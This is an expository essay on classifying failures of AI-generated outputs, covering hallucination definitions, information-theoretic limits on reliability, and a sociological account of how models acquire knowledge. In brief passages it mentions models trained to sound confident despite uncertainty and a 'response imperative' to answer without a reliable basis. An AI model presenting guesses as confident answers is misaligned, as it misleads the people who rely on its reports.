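# Classifying the failures of AI-generated outputs, and whether such a classification can be complete

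## What a failure is, and what it means for a classification to be complete

AI systems produce text, computer code and, when they work as agents, actions such as clicking a button or editing a file. Any of these outputs can go wrong. A summary can contain a false number, a program can crash, and an answer can leave out what its reader needed. People who build or study these systems sort such failures into named categories, and the result is called a classification or, more often, a taxonomy. Engineers can use one to decide what to repair first, and researchers can use one to compare systems or decide what to test for.

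Much of this research concerns hallucination in large language models, which generate text piece by piece from patterns in their training data. Hallucination is a family of failures in which a model produces fluent content that the source or the facts do not support. Many classifications of hallucination exist, and some have the word "comprehensive" in the title. Gaps in these classifications matter because engineers are unlikely to test for a failure that nobody has named. But whether a classification has gaps depends on what counts as a failure, which is less settled than one might expect.

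### A notice and its summary

Take an invented notice from a town's water utility:

> In March we tested 240 homes in Calder Bay for lead. In 18 of them the water exceeded the legal limit. Old service pipes are probably the cause. We will replace the pipes free of charge. Households must apply by 30 June.

A resident asks an AI system for a short summary and gets this:

> Calder Bay's water utility tested 240 homes for lead in March and found 81 above the legal limit. Old service pipes are the cause. The utility, which serves about 50,000 people, will replace the pipes free of charge.

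Four things look wrong. The number 18 has become 81. The word "probably" is missing, so a guess reads as a finding. The deadline is also missing. The figure of 50,000 people is not in the notice, though it may well be true. Each is a failure event, meaning one concrete case in which an output falls short of the standard someone judges it by.

What counts as a failure depends on the standard used to judge the summary. If the utility misprinted its notice and 81 homes really did exceed the limit, the summary misreports the notice but is right about the homes. The missing deadline is the worst of the four failures for a resident who asked "what do I have to do?", but it is not a failure for one who asked only what the tests found. Every summary deliberately leaves out most of its source, so someone has to decide, on grounds the notice doesn't supply, what the summary must keep.

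Engineers faced the same difficulty long before language models. In *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (2004), Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues defined a failure as an event in which a system's service deviates from correct service. Service is correct when the system does what it is for, so a system can match its specification and still fail if the specification described its purpose badly. They concede that failures can be "subjective and disputable", and that people may recognise one only afterwards, from its consequences.

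For hallucination, Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, build the standard into the definition. They imagine a model that receives a passage placing Sherlock Holmes at 221B Baker Street. Someone asks where Holmes lives, and the model answers that Holmes is fictional and has no real address. A researcher who works on summaries might call this a hallucination, since it contradicts the passage. A researcher who works on general question answering might not, since it is true. Every such judgement, they argue, presupposes three choices:

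- a reference world, which fixes what counts as true;
- a view, which fixes how much of that world the model could see;
- a conflict policy, which fixes which source wins when two disagree.

Given these choices, a truth function T assigns each claim c in the output y one of three values: true, false or unknown. If C(y) is the set of claims in y, then y contains a hallucination exactly when T assigns false to at least one c in C(y).

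We can apply this definition to the water summary, using the notice as the reference world and a policy that nothing overrides it. "Tested 240 homes" is then true, "81 above the legal limit" is false, and "serves about 50,000 people" is unknown. "Old service pipes are the cause" is harder to classify. Liu and colleagues warn against collapsing "X is likely true" into "X is true", so the notice does not make the claim true, but it does not contradict it either, and "unknown" seems to fit best. The missing deadline gets no value, because the function evaluates only claims in the output. The definition therefore catches one of the four failures. This is not an objection to it, since it is meant to define only hallucination, but it does mean that a list of hallucinations, however long, would not cover every kind of failure.

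### When the standard is wrong

If a standard contains errors, correct outputs can be recorded as failures. In *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) gave five AI agents 50 unpublished research calculations in theoretical physics and compared the final answers with solutions from the experts who had contributed the problems. The best agent, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with web access, got 49 right. The graders had initially marked several more of its answers wrong, but when they went back to the experts, they found subtle errors in the experts' solutions. Astra's answer proved correct in every one of these cases.

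Anyone who had sorted those "failures" into categories in the meantime would have been classifying mistakes in the answer key. Two other problem statements left conventions open, so the grading key had to accept more than one answer. This kind of rechecking finds only some of the errors in a standard, because a grader sees no disagreement to investigate when the key and the model make the same mistake.

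### Two divisions of hallucination

The most common division separates faithfulness (agreement with the input) from factuality (agreement with the world). *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2022) recommends keeping the two apart. *The Map of Misbelief* (Hajji, Bouguerra and Arnez, 2025) describes a model that receives a text stating that Google was founded in 2001 and answers 1998, which is factually right but unfaithful to the input. The physics test produced a real case of unfaithfulness. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 took its initial data from a relevant published paper, although the problem specified other data. It did not do this when it worked without web access.

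Hajji and colleagues draw a stronger conclusion from the Google case. They argue that the division is inadequate because it would automatically count any correct answer as faithful. This objection seems unfair. Ji and colleagues judge faithfulness against the source and factuality against world knowledge, so the division can classify "1998" as factual but unfaithful.

The other common division, intrinsic against extrinsic, is more confused, because authors use the same two words for different things. Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020), in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, studied one-sentence summaries of BBC articles. They called a hallucination intrinsic if it misrepresents material from the article, and extrinsic if it adds material that the article does not contain. Ji and colleagues cite this work for their own categories but define intrinsic content as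 contradicting the source, and extrinsic content as neither supported nor contradicted by it.

The two definitions can classify the same error differently. One summary changed the politician Zac Goldsmith's name to "Nigel Goldsmith". Maynez and colleagues label "Nigel" extrinsic because the name is not in the article, but under the 2022 wording it is intrinsic because it contradicts the article. The number 81 in the water summary arguably changes category in the same way.

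Later authors moved the line again. Huang, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models*, describe extrinsic content as content that nobody can verify from the source or from external knowledge bases, so a public record of the utility's customers would be enough to take the 50,000 out of the category. Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *HalluLens*, redefine "extrinsic" as inconsistent with the model's training data, and count anything that the input fails to support as intrinsic. Two parts of the water summary come out as follows:

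| Definition | What "extrinsic" means | "81" homes | "About 50,000 people" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maynez and colleagues | It uses material that the source does not contain | Arguably extrinsic | Extrinsic |
| Ji and colleagues | The source neither supports nor contradicts it | Intrinsic | Extrinsic |
| Huang and colleagues | Neither the source nor outside knowledge can verify it | Intrinsic | Extrinsic, unless an outside record settles it |
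| Bang and colleagues | It is inconsistent with the training data | Intrinsic | Intrinsic |

Bang and colleagues proposed the newest definition because a chatbot often has no source document to be faithful to, and they wanted a reference that does not require deciding what is true. In their example, a model whose training data ends in September 2023 names Tokyo as the host of the most recent Summer Olympics. That answer is false after the 2024 Paris games, but it agrees with what the model learned, so they do not count it as a hallucination.

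The drawback is that the reference is hard to inspect. Their tests assume that Wikipedia is in the training data, and *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (Agnimo, Korba and colleagues, 2026) adopts the same definitions and also uses Wikipedia as a stand-in. In practice, an "extrinsic" rate of this kind largely measures agreement with Wikipedia and is not comparable with a rate under the 2022 wording.

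The two divisions also don't nest: neither is a subdivision of the other. In *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025), a factuality hallucination can be either intrinsic or extrinsic, so anyone who merges the two pairs into one list of four categories will classify many events twice.

Maynez and colleagues reported no consensus on whether a true addition is a failure. They favoured accepting additions that are correct and improve the summary, although over 90 per cent of the extrinsic additions their annotators identified were wrong. Ji and colleagues observe that tolerance for additions is very low in summaries and higher in open conversation, where users also want to be engaged. The same sentence giving the figure of 50,000 people might therefore be acceptable in a chat about the town but count as a failure in an official digest of the notice.

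### Events, categories, modes and remedies

Suppose everyone agreed on the standard. It would still be unclear what a list of failures lists. Arbuzov, Mosbacker and colleagues (2026), in *The Architecture of Errors*, complain that error analysis routinely runs four things together, and they number them as levels:

- L1, failure events: the concrete errors that someone observed, such as the 81 in this particular summary.
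- L2, named categories: the labels under which researchers group events, such as "contradicted number".
- L3, failure modes: the underlying, recurring ways of failing that the labels try to capture.
- L4, remedies: the tools or changes that remove failures, such as a program that checks figures.

Researchers observe the events and choose the categories. They cannot observe the failure modes directly, so Arbuzov and colleagues treat the categories as a noisy proxy for them. One annotator might file the 81 under "contradiction", another under "numerical error", and a third under "transposed digits". Each label suggests a different failure mode: inattention to the source, trouble with numbers in general, or a slip in copying. Researchers cannot tell from a single event which mode produced it. The number of categories therefore depends partly on how finely they chose to divide the events, and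 researchers who list 17 categories have not necessarily found more failure modes than those who list eight.

Grouping failures by remedy produces yet another classification. Arbuzov and colleagues point out that a Python interpreter, which lets a model run calculations as code, can remove errors in arithmetic, unit conversion, counting and dates. In the water example, a program that looks up every number from the summary in the notice would flag both the 81 and the 50,000, which two of the four definitions in the table treat differently. It would not flag the missing "probably".

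Causes are separate from all four levels. Avižienis and colleagues define a fault as the supposed cause of an error, and an error as a part of the system's state that may lead to a failure. A failure occurs only when the deviation reaches the service that the user receives, and many errors never reach it. Huang and colleagues similarly discuss causes in data, training and text generation separately from their types of hallucination.

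Liu and colleagues say they mean to cover only false beliefs about the world, not cases in which training has pushed a model to sound confident although it "knows" that it is uncertain. But their formal test depends only on whether the output contains a false claim. The excluded cases also produce false claims, so they meet the test too, and a reader cannot tell from the output which of the two happened.

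Harms follow from failures, and the same failure can harm one reader and not another. The missing deadline does not affect a reader in another town, but a resident of Calder Bay may have to pay for new pipes because of it. Avižienis and colleagues account for this by allowing one failure mode to have different severities, from minor to catastrophic, depending on how the damage compares with the benefit of correct service.

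A list that mixes causes, failures and harms soon produces overlapping categories. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (Cossio, 2025) has a separate chapter for causes, but it also lists "adversarial attacks", which are a cause, as a type of factual error. It makes "ethical violations", which are a harm, a category alongside factual errors. One of its examples, a chatbot's false claim that a mayor had gone to prison for bribery, is both a factual error and an ethical violation.

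### Exclusive, exhaustive, complete

Categories are exclusive when no failure event belongs to more than one of them. A classification is exhaustive when every possible failure event in its stated domain belongs to at least one category. The two properties are independent, and the four obvious labels for the water summary (contradiction, overstatement, omission, unsupported addition) are neither exclusive nor exhaustive. The lost "probably" is an omission, because the summary lacks a word that mattered, and also an overstatement, because the remaining claim is too strong. Annotators could remove this overlap with a rule of precedence that allows "omission" only where no other label fits.

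Exhaustiveness is harder to repair. Avižienis and colleagues distinguish failures of content from failures of timing, and a flawless summary that reaches the resident on 1 July is a timing failure that none of the four labels covers. Adding a category called "other" always makes the list exhaustive, but that category gives no information about the failures placed in it.

Calling a classification complete can mean any of three things. The first is that it is complete by logic, so its categories cover every possible case. For example, a notice that does not contradict itself must support a given claim, contradict it, or do neither. We can know there is no fourth case without reading any summaries, but this guarantee has limits. It applies only to the claims a summary makes, so it does not cover omissions such as the missing deadline. The "neither" category also does not distinguish between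 true additions, inventions and inflated guesses.

They may mean instead that it is complete so far, meaning that every failure event people have examined fits a named category other than "other". This claim is about a sample and the people who judged it, so any flaw in their standard also affects the claim.

The engineering taxonomy of 2004 shows how much these two claims can differ. Avižienis and colleagues describe faults from eight viewpoints with two values each, such as natural or human-made, which gives 2⁸ = 256 conceivable combinations. Some make no sense, such as those that give a natural fault an intent. They identified 31 combinations as likely and added that more might be found. The set of 256 is complete by logic, but the list of 31 depends on a judgement about which faults occur. They promise only to keep their taxonomy complete "to the extent that this is possible".

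The most ambitious claim is that a classification is complete for the future, meaning that it will cover every failure of later systems. The history of the word "hallucination" gives reason to doubt such a claim. According to Liu and colleagues, the word first meant translations unrelated to their source text, then unsupported content in summaries, then false statements in general, and now it also covers actions. A list made for translations would have had no entry for one of their examples, an agent that tries to click a "Submit" button on a page that has only "Confirm Payment" and "Cancel".

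Arbuzov and colleagues accept that new failure modes can keep appearing without limit across all possible tasks and tools. They therefore restrict their claim to what they call a patch, which is a fixed combination of tasks, data formats, users, knowledge sources, evaluation criteria, policies and workflow length over a fixed period. Reviewing contracts from one jurisdiction is a different patch from reviewing contracts from several. They treat the set of failure modes inside a patch as finite or effectively capped, and state that they assume this rather than derive it. Because the evaluation criteria are part of the patch, a new standard can add failure modes even if the model stays the same. If the utility starts to require a Welsh version of every summary, an English-only summary that passed last week is now a failure, and none of the four labels clearly covers it.

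## Information theory: where information is lost between request and output

A request to an AI system passes through several stages before the system produces an answer. If every failure were a loss of information at one of those stages, a list of the stages would be a complete classification of failures. Information theory, which the mathematician Claude Shannon set out in 1948, makes this idea precise enough to test by measuring how much information each stage passes on.

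### Bits kept, lost and added

Suppose that the Calder Bay utility issues hundreds of notices and that half of them set a deadline. Let S, for source, be the answer to the question "does this notice set a deadline?" Entropy measures, in bits, how uncertain we are about S before we read the notice. If the answer is yes with probability p, then

H(S) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

If half of notices set a deadline (p = 1/2), the entropy is one bit, the maximum for a yes-or-no fact. If 90 per cent do, the entropy drops to 0.47 bits, because we could guess "yes" every time and seldom be wrong.

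Now let O, for output, be whether the AI system's summary contains a deadline. The conditional entropy H(S|O) is the uncertainty about S that remains, on average, once we have read the summary. Mutual information is the amount by which reading the summary reduced our uncertainty, and it comes out the same in both directions:

I(S;O) = H(S) − H(S|O) = H(O) − H(O|S)

Rearranging the first half gives H(S) = I(S;O) + H(S|O), so every bit of the source is either kept or lost. The second half gives H(O) = I(S;O) + H(O|S), where H(O|S) is what the system added, the variation in the output that the source does not explain.

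A system might get the deadline question wrong in a random 10 per cent of summaries, equally often in each direction. Whichever answer a summary gives, there is a one in ten chance that it is wrong, so 0.47 bits of uncertainty remain and only 0.53 of the original 1 bit is kept. The loss is this large, even though the system is right 90 per cent of the time, because the reader can't tell which summaries are wrong. If the system left the question blank in those 10 per cent of cases, 0.9 bits would be kept.

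| System | Bits kept | Bits lost | Bits added | Summaries that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always right | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| Errs at random | 0.53 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 10% |
| Drops a random half of the deadlines, invents none | 0.31 | 0.69 | 0.50 | 25% |
| Puts a deadline in every summary | 0 | 1 | 0 | 50% |

The last two rows show that "lost" and "added" do not correspond to omission and invention. The third system invents nothing but still adds half a bit, because the notice does not determine which deadlines it will drop. The fourth invents a deadline for every notice that has none, but adds no information because its output never varies. The division into kept and lost is complete by logic, but an annotator would use different categories.

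### What later stages cannot restore

Suppose that a second AI system condenses each summary into a text message and sees only the summary. It cannot recover a deadline that the summary dropped, except by guessing. The data-processing inequality states this in general. If O depends on S only through an intermediate stage T, then

I(S;O) ≤ I(S;T)

Once T is known, O adds no information about S, so T and O together carry as much information about S as T alone. O alone cannot carry more than the pair, so it cannot carry more than T. In the example, if both systems err at random 10 per cent of the time, the message is wrong in 18 per cent of cases, when exactly one of them errs, and it carries only 0.32 bits of information about the source. The inequality assumes that the second system has no other access to the source. A system that could open the original notice might well restore the deadline.

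The information bottleneck, a method that Naftali Tishby, Fernando Pereira and William Bialek published in 1999, loses information on purpose. It looks for a compressed version T of an input X that still predicts a target Y, by minimising

I(X;T) − β I(T;Y)

The first term penalizes every bit of the input that T retains, the second rewards every bit that helps to predict the target, and β sets their relative weight. If the input is the water notice and the target is what a resident has to do, a good T keeps "apply by 30 June" and discards details such as the number of homes tested, so most of the information loss is desirable.

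Many authors use the phrase more loosely, for any stage that passes on less than it receives. Cheng and Cotterell (2026), in *A Formal Limitation on Learning Human Language From Textual Corpora*, conclude that the wording of an utterance is a bottleneck on what a reader can learn of its meaning, but they do not minimise such an objective. In this loose sense every summary is a bottleneck, so we cannot tell from the term alone whether a given loss is a failure.

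### From full context to output

Majumdar (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, a working paper from June, follows the losses through a language model stage by stage. The argument uses five quantities:

- Y, the target output, meaning the answer that would be right;
- X, the prompt;
- C, the latent context, meaning whatever bears on the right answer but is missing from the prompt;
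- T, the model's internal representation of the prompt;
- Ŷ, the output that the model produces.

They form a chain in which each stage depends on the earlier ones only through its neighbour:

Y ↔ (X, C) ↔ X ↔ T ↔ Ŷ

Information about the right answer can be lost at three stages. Latent context is lost between the full context and the prompt. Whatever the model fails to encode is lost between the prompt and the internal representation, and whatever it encodes but does not use is lost between that representation and the output. The deadline could be missing from the water summary because nobody told the system that the reader wanted to know what to do, because the model did not encode the deadline, or because it encoded the deadline but left it out.

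Applying the data-processing inequality at each link gives I(Ŷ;Y) ≤ I(T;Y) ≤ I(X;Y). Dividing by H(Y) yields what Majumdar calls the reliability ceiling:

R* = I(X;Y) / H(Y)

The prompt resolves some fraction of the uncertainty about the right answer. That fraction does not depend on the model, so a larger model or more training data cannot raise it.

Majumdar divides the shortfall, 1 − R*, into two parts. The resolvable gap is the share of the uncertainty due to latent context that exists somewhere, such as a record in a database, and could in principle go into the prompt. The subjective gap is the share due to latent context that has no fixed value, because what counts as right depends on the reader or on taste.

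Suppose a good reply to a Calder Bay resident depends on three independent questions, each with two equally likely answers: whether the notice sets a deadline, whether the water in the resident's home exceeded the limit, and whether the reply should open with a warning or with reassurance. The right reply then has an entropy of three bits. The notice is in the prompt and settles the first question, so R* is 1/3. The utility's records could settle the second, so the resolvable gap is 1/3. If readers differ about the third, the subjective gap is also 1/3.

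These two gaps divide tasks into three classes. In "fully verifiable" tasks, such as arithmetic, both gaps are zero. In "ideally verifiable" tasks, such as factual questions that a search could answer, only the resolvable gap is positive. In "unverifiable" tasks, such as creative writing, the subjective gap is positive. Neither gap can be negative, so no fourth class is possible and the classification is logically complete. However, it classifies tasks rather than failures, so two very different failures on the same task fall in the same class.

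The two gaps add up to the whole shortfall only if the prompt and both kinds of context together fix the right answer, which Majumdar assumes. Cheng and Cotterell leave room for a remainder. For a speaker's intended meaning M, an utterance U and a context C, they write

H(M|U) = H(M|U,C) + I(M;C|U)

The first term on the right is ambiguity that survives even in full context, and the second is what only the context can resolve. They turn the total into a limit on accuracy: with k possible meanings, the probability p that any reader of the utterance alone recovers the right one satisfies

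p ≤ 1 − (H(M|U) − h(p)) / log₂(k − 1)

where h(p) is the entropy of a yes-or-no fact with probability p.

They tested this on about 905,000 Chinese television subtitles. Mandarin speakers can leave out a pronoun that the situation makes obvious, as in "have chewing gum?", and about 20 per cent of the subtitles did so. The limit for naming the intended pronoun from the subtitle alone was about 93 per cent. A simple rule, which copied the pronoun if there was one and otherwise guessed "I", scored 85 per cent. Predictors trained on the internal states of six language and vision-language models did little better. The calculation assumes that viewers would understand every line, and it applies only to isolated lines. The limit is different for an assistant that also sees the preceding conversation.

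### What the ceiling does and does not limit

Despite its name, the reliability ceiling, R*, does not limit how often a model can be right. If a prompt contains a hint that is right nine times in ten, R* is 0.53, as it is for the 10 per cent channel, but a model that repeats the hint is right 90 per cent of the time.

A more serious difficulty is that harmless variety among good outputs lowers the ceiling. A good summary of the water notice could begin with the test results or with the free pipes. If the people who write reference summaries vary in which they put first, the formula counts their choice as uncertainty about the right answer, because the notice does not determine it. Majumdar concedes this for computer code, where many programs satisfy one specification, and measures the ceiling there by whether a program passes its tests.

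Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, a revised version from July, partly meets the objection by adding a tolerance. An output now succeeds if it lies within a chosen distance of the reference answer. If F is the probability of success, L the length of the output in tokens (the units in which models write text), V the number of distinct tokens, and N the largest number of reference answers that lie within tolerance of any single output, then

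1 − F ≥ (H(Y) − log₂(2N)) / (L log₂ V) − R*

In a toy task with ten yes-or-no tokens, all 1,024 outputs are equally likely to be the reference before the prompt is given. The prompt settles four of the ten tokens, so R* is 0.4. If only an exact match counts, N is 1 and the model must fail at least half the time. If one output can match 32 references, the lower bound on the failure rate falls to zero.

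The bound is loose. With exact matching, even the best model in this example would fail 63 times in 64. The bound also leaves R* unchanged, so the ceiling still counts harmless variety. Someone has to choose the distance and the tolerance, which amounts to choosing the standard.

The ceiling also depends on what the input includes. Majumdar proves that extra context Z raises the ceiling by I(Z;Y|X)/H(Y), and that this gain cannot exceed the resolvable gap if Z bears only on resolvable matters. In the three-bit example, looking up the resident's test result would raise the ceiling from 1/3 to 2/3. A system that can search records or ask its user questions partly chooses its own input, so the ceiling for the first prompt does not limit what it can eventually achieve. It could also ask the resident which opening they prefer. Majumdar lists a user's style preferences as resolvable context, so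 much of the "subjective" gap may also be resolvable for a particular reader.

Even a ceiling of 1 is little assurance that a model will succeed, because entropy doesn't measure how much computation an answer requires. The product of two large prime numbers determines both primes, so a request to find them has zero entropy, although the calculation may take too long to be practical. Majumdar acknowledges that a fully determined answer can be intractable. When a model fails on such a task, the cause is not missing information in the prompt.

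The ceiling has little empirical support. Majumdar compared the best scores on public test suites and how closely the top five models' scores cluster. On most of the seven writing tests, the leading models cluster well below the maximum, while on the mathematics tests where they cluster, the best scores are nearly perfect. This fits the theory, but the models could also share a weakness, or the writing tests could have a top mark that nobody can reach.

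Finally, the chain leaves out what a model learned in training. Majumdar treats missing world knowledge as context that is absent from the prompt, so the model never observes it. But a model can name the capital of France even when the prompt doesn't contain the answer, because the answer is stored in the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts.

### Limited memory and false facts

In *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality*, Guo and Li (2026) ask which errors are likely when a model has too little memory to store the facts it is given. They consider facts that nobody can infer from other facts, such as telephone numbers. In their setup, a small random subset of a very large set of plausible statements is true. The model is trained on the true statements and later gives each statement a confidence score between 0 and 1. Guo and Li measure the model's memory as the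 mutual information between its parameters and the set of facts.

Their main result is a rate-distortion theorem, meaning one that gives the least memory compatible with a given level of error. As facts become rare among plausible statements, the least memory per fact approaches the smallest possible value of

KL(scores on facts ‖ scores on non-facts)

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures in bits how sharply the first distribution of scores differs from the second. A model that scored facts and non-facts alike would need no memory at all.

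Guo and Li show that a model with too little memory to store every fact minimizes logarithmic loss by giving all facts the same high score, giving a fraction q of non-facts that score too, and giving the remaining non-facts a score of zero. Logarithmic loss is the usual training penalty, and it grows steeply as a model becomes more confident in a wrong answer. Forgetting some facts, or becoming unsure of everything, is not optimal under this penalty. The best model needs log₂(1/q) bits of memory per fact, so with ten bits per fact about one non-fact in a thousand looks true, and each further bit halves that share. Non-facts are so numerous that even a small share can be a large number. If there were a million plausible falsehoods for every fact, a model with ten bits per fact would still score nearly a thousand of them as highly as the fact itself.

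A doorman who remembers only the guests' initials has a similar problem. He admits every guest and any stranger who shares a guest's initials. Being more cautious does not help, because he remembers nothing that distinguishes such a stranger from a guest. Likewise, in the theorem, any cut-off that rejects the convincing falsehoods also rejects all the facts.

The experiments roughly agree with the theory. Guo and Li trained small models to recognise 15,145 random strings of letters, and some strings outside the set scored as high as those inside it. For one model size, the scores implied about 12 per cent more memory than the theoretical minimum for the same error. They then fine-tuned a pretrained language model on 10,000 invented identity numbers and, separately, on 10,000 real book numbers. These runs used 14 to 22 per cent more memory than the minimum. Pretraining made learning faster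 but did not measurably improve the final trade-off between memory and error.

The theorem is unusual in predicting what form the errors take. Some other impossibility theorems about hallucination rest on the limits of what programs can compute, not on limited memory. This theorem assumes an idealised setting in which facts have no pattern, the model can count everything it was not taught as false, and training makes the best possible use of memory. It shows that limited memory would be enough to produce confident false statements, but not how many of the false statements in deployed systems arise this way. It also takes the set of facts as given, whereas a sociological account of failure begins with how models acquire their knowledge. Guo and Li point out that retrieval from an external store lifts the memory limit, so the theorem explains little about the water summary, whose source was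 in the prompt.

### Present in the prompt, absent from the answer

*Attention Deficits in Language Models* (Karim, Sheaib and colleagues, 2026) defines a procedural hallucination as a failure in which the prompt determines the answer by an explicit rule, but the model gives a different answer. In the paper's main test, the prompt assigns a word to one key, such as "apple" to KEY1, and another word to a second key. Filler text follows each assignment, and the prompt ends by asking for the word assigned to the first key. There are about 50 candidate words, so a random guess is correct about 2 per cent of the time.

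They separate two kinds of error. In a gating error, the model outputs something that is not a candidate, such as a punctuation mark. In a binding error, it outputs the wrong candidate. These two kinds cover every error on the task, because any wrong output is either a candidate or not.

Karim and colleagues tested whether the right word was still present inside the model when it made a binding error. They trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a value from a model's internal activations. With 256 tokens of filler, the small model Qwen2.5-3B answered 20 per cent of 800 questions correctly. When it chose a wrong candidate, the probe recovered the right word 74 per cent of the time. In those cases, the right word reached the internal representation but was lost before the output. They describe this as the difference between available information, I(right word; internal state),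 and used information, I(right word; output).

The gap narrows as the filler grows. At 512 tokens the model got nothing right and the probe's success rate fell to 39 per cent, which suggests that information was also being lost earlier in the chain. A probe also shows only that a trained classifier can extract the word, not that the model could use it.

With 1,024 tokens of filler, repeating the assignment every 128 tokens raised Qwen2.5-3B's correct answers from 0 to 399 out of 400. Karim and colleagues designed control conditions with empty and false reminders but reported results only for the true ones, so part of the gain could come from repeating the format. The probe's success rates of 74 and 39 per cent come from one small model, and nearly all the tasks were artificial. The researchers leave open whether the same mechanism explains errors on real documents.

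The output looks the same wherever the information was lost, which makes failures hard to classify. An annotator who has only the water summary can see that the deadline is missing, but cannot tell whether the model failed to encode it or encoded it and did not use it. These failures have different remedies, but telling them apart requires access to the model's internal activations, which outside researchers usually do not have for commercial systems. A classification by link sorts failures by cause, so people who examine only outputs mostly cannot apply it.

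### Measuring loss by type of information

Outputs do allow a cruder measurement of how much of each type of information survives. In two forum posts, an independent researcher tried this on 1,000 news articles with two older summarisation models, BART and its smaller derivative DistilBART. The six types were people, places, sums of money, dates, other numbers and negations. For each type, S records whether an article contains it and O records whether the summary preserves it. The score is the uncertainty coefficient, I(S;O)/H(S), which the researcher calls the coverage ratio.

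On ROUGE-L, a standard score for how far a summary's wording overlaps with a human-written one, BART got 0.240 and DistilBART 0.232. The gap is 0.8 points on a 100-point scale, not the 8 points one of the posts gives. DistilBART did better on the uncertainty coefficient for all six types, by the most for money (0.29 against 0.21) and the least for negations (0.12 against 0.11). The other post counts only four of the six as clear wins, leaving out people and negations.

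Two systems with similar overall scores may plausibly lose different things, and the study illustrates this but cannot establish much more. It records a single yes or no per article and type, which does not show which of an article's many numbers survived. Simple text patterns or an automatic name recogniser detected most types, and both make mistakes. The posts also report that higher ROUGE-L scores go with lower coefficients, but this rests on only eight combinations of model and prompt, four for each model, so it may largely reflect the difference between the two models.

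The coefficient also depends on how common a type of information is in the news, so it is easy to misread as the share of information preserved. Suppose a summariser keeps a random half of whatever it finds and invents nothing. If half the articles mention money, its coefficient for money is 0.31, as in the third row of the earlier table. If 95 per cent do, the coefficient drops to 0.17, although the summariser treats each article the same way. Comparing two models on the same articles is therefore safer than comparing two types of information.

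### The inverted answer

The table could include a fifth system that puts a deadline in its summary exactly when the notice has none. A reader who knew about the reversal could work out the truth every time, so H(S|O) is zero. The system keeps the whole bit and adds nothing. Its figures match the perfect system's in every column but the last, where 100 per cent of its summaries are wrong. It would also score a perfect 1 on the uncertainty coefficient.

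Karim and colleagues give a formula for the least information an output must carry at a given error rate. With two equally likely answers, the formula reduces to 1 − h(error rate). This gives 0.53 bits when the system errs 10 per cent of the time, zero when it errs half the time, and one bit when it always errs.

Mutual information depends only on how reliably outputs vary with sources, not on what the outputs mean. The 81 in the water summary is 18 with its digits reversed. A summariser that reversed every number this way, keeping any zeros, would preserve all the information in the figures but misinform nearly everyone who read the summary.

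A system that inverts every answer loses no information, so to count its outputs as failures, someone has to specify which output is right for which source. Guo and Li do this with penalties for wrong scores, and Majumdar does it with a distance from the reference answer. In each case the standard comes from outside the information measure. The links of the chain may give a complete account of where information is lost, but they don't account for this kind of failure.

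## A conceptual argument: failures traced to how models acquire knowledge

Four British researchers look for the origin of failures further back than the prompt, in how a person or a model comes to know anything. In *More problems of large language models in comparison with human knowledge*, which appeared in the journal *AI & Society* in June 2026, Harry Collins, Simon Thorne, Paul Newbury and Rob Evans argue that the failures of language models have one main cause: the sources from which models get their information. They sort 13 kinds of problem into three groups:

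- failures of reflexivity (three kinds), where reflexivity means judging one's own expertise before making a claim;
- failures in the way models interact with people (four kinds);
- simple technical mistakes (six kinds).

They illustrate each kind with one example. They hope that the classification is exhaustive, and they invite additions if it is not.

*New research identifies fundamental weaknesses in AI language models* (2026), Cardiff Metropolitan University's news release about the paper, describes several of the weaknesses. One is the "response imperative", a tendency to answer whether or not the system has a reliable basis for the answer. Models also lack a moral compass and a "classroom sensibility", the sense people acquire early in life of when evidence is sufficient and when to admit uncertainty. Whoever trains or modifies a model can skew its answers for political or commercial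 ends.

### What a child learns first

Collins (2024), a sociologist of science, had set out the reasoning two years earlier in *Why artificial intelligence needs sociology of knowledge*. Collins divides socialisation, the process by which people absorb the language and values of the groups they live in, into three stages. Small children learn to speak and pick up basic moral concepts at home. They learn to read and write at school, and later learn a specialism in higher education or an apprenticeship. A language model has no equivalent of the first stage and starts partway through the second, with text.

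Collins speculates that children learn what truth is because their parents name things consistently. If a parent called the same object a rattle one day and a dog the next, the child might never learn that there is a stable world to describe. A good early education is therefore narrow, whereas models learn from the internet, which contains every kind of opinion. They still learn good English, because nearly everyone who writes online writes fluently, but those writers disagree about facts. When Collins asked ChatGPT who he was, it credited him with six books. One had the wrong title and date, one apparently did not exist, and two were altered titles of other people's books.

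Collins argues that a lack of consciousness does not by itself explain why models make such mistakes. Collins imagines a newborn baby who can miraculously read and learns about the world only from the internet. The baby would be conscious but would have no better idea of what to believe.

Developers try to supply the missing stage afterwards by having people rank a model's answers and training it to prefer the higher-ranked ones. Collins calls this retrospective socialisation. The survey *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (2026) similarly attributes models' inconsistent moral reasoning to learning only from text, whereas people develop such reasoning through experience. Testing this explanation directly would require giving one model a humanlike upbringing and comparing it with a similar model that learned only from text. Collins thinks systems able to understand speech and recognise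 objects might one day make this possible.

### A paper that physicists ignored

Collins and Thorne (2026), in *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse*, present evidence that experts also rely on tacit knowledge, which no text contains. One of their examples is an early high-voltage laser. Scientists who worked from a circuit diagram naturally stood a heavy capacitor on the bench, and the laser failed. Scientists who had spent time with a successful group copied the way it mounted the capacitor, upside down above the electrode. That position kept one wire short and its inductance low, but most of them learned the reason only later.

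Collins looked for the same kind of knowledge in scientific judgement. He sent a small group of gravitational-wave physicists a paper in which a physics professor attacked the standard design of their detectors, and asked whether they would follow it up. One called the paper professionally done, with clear figures, but the physicists chose not to study it further.

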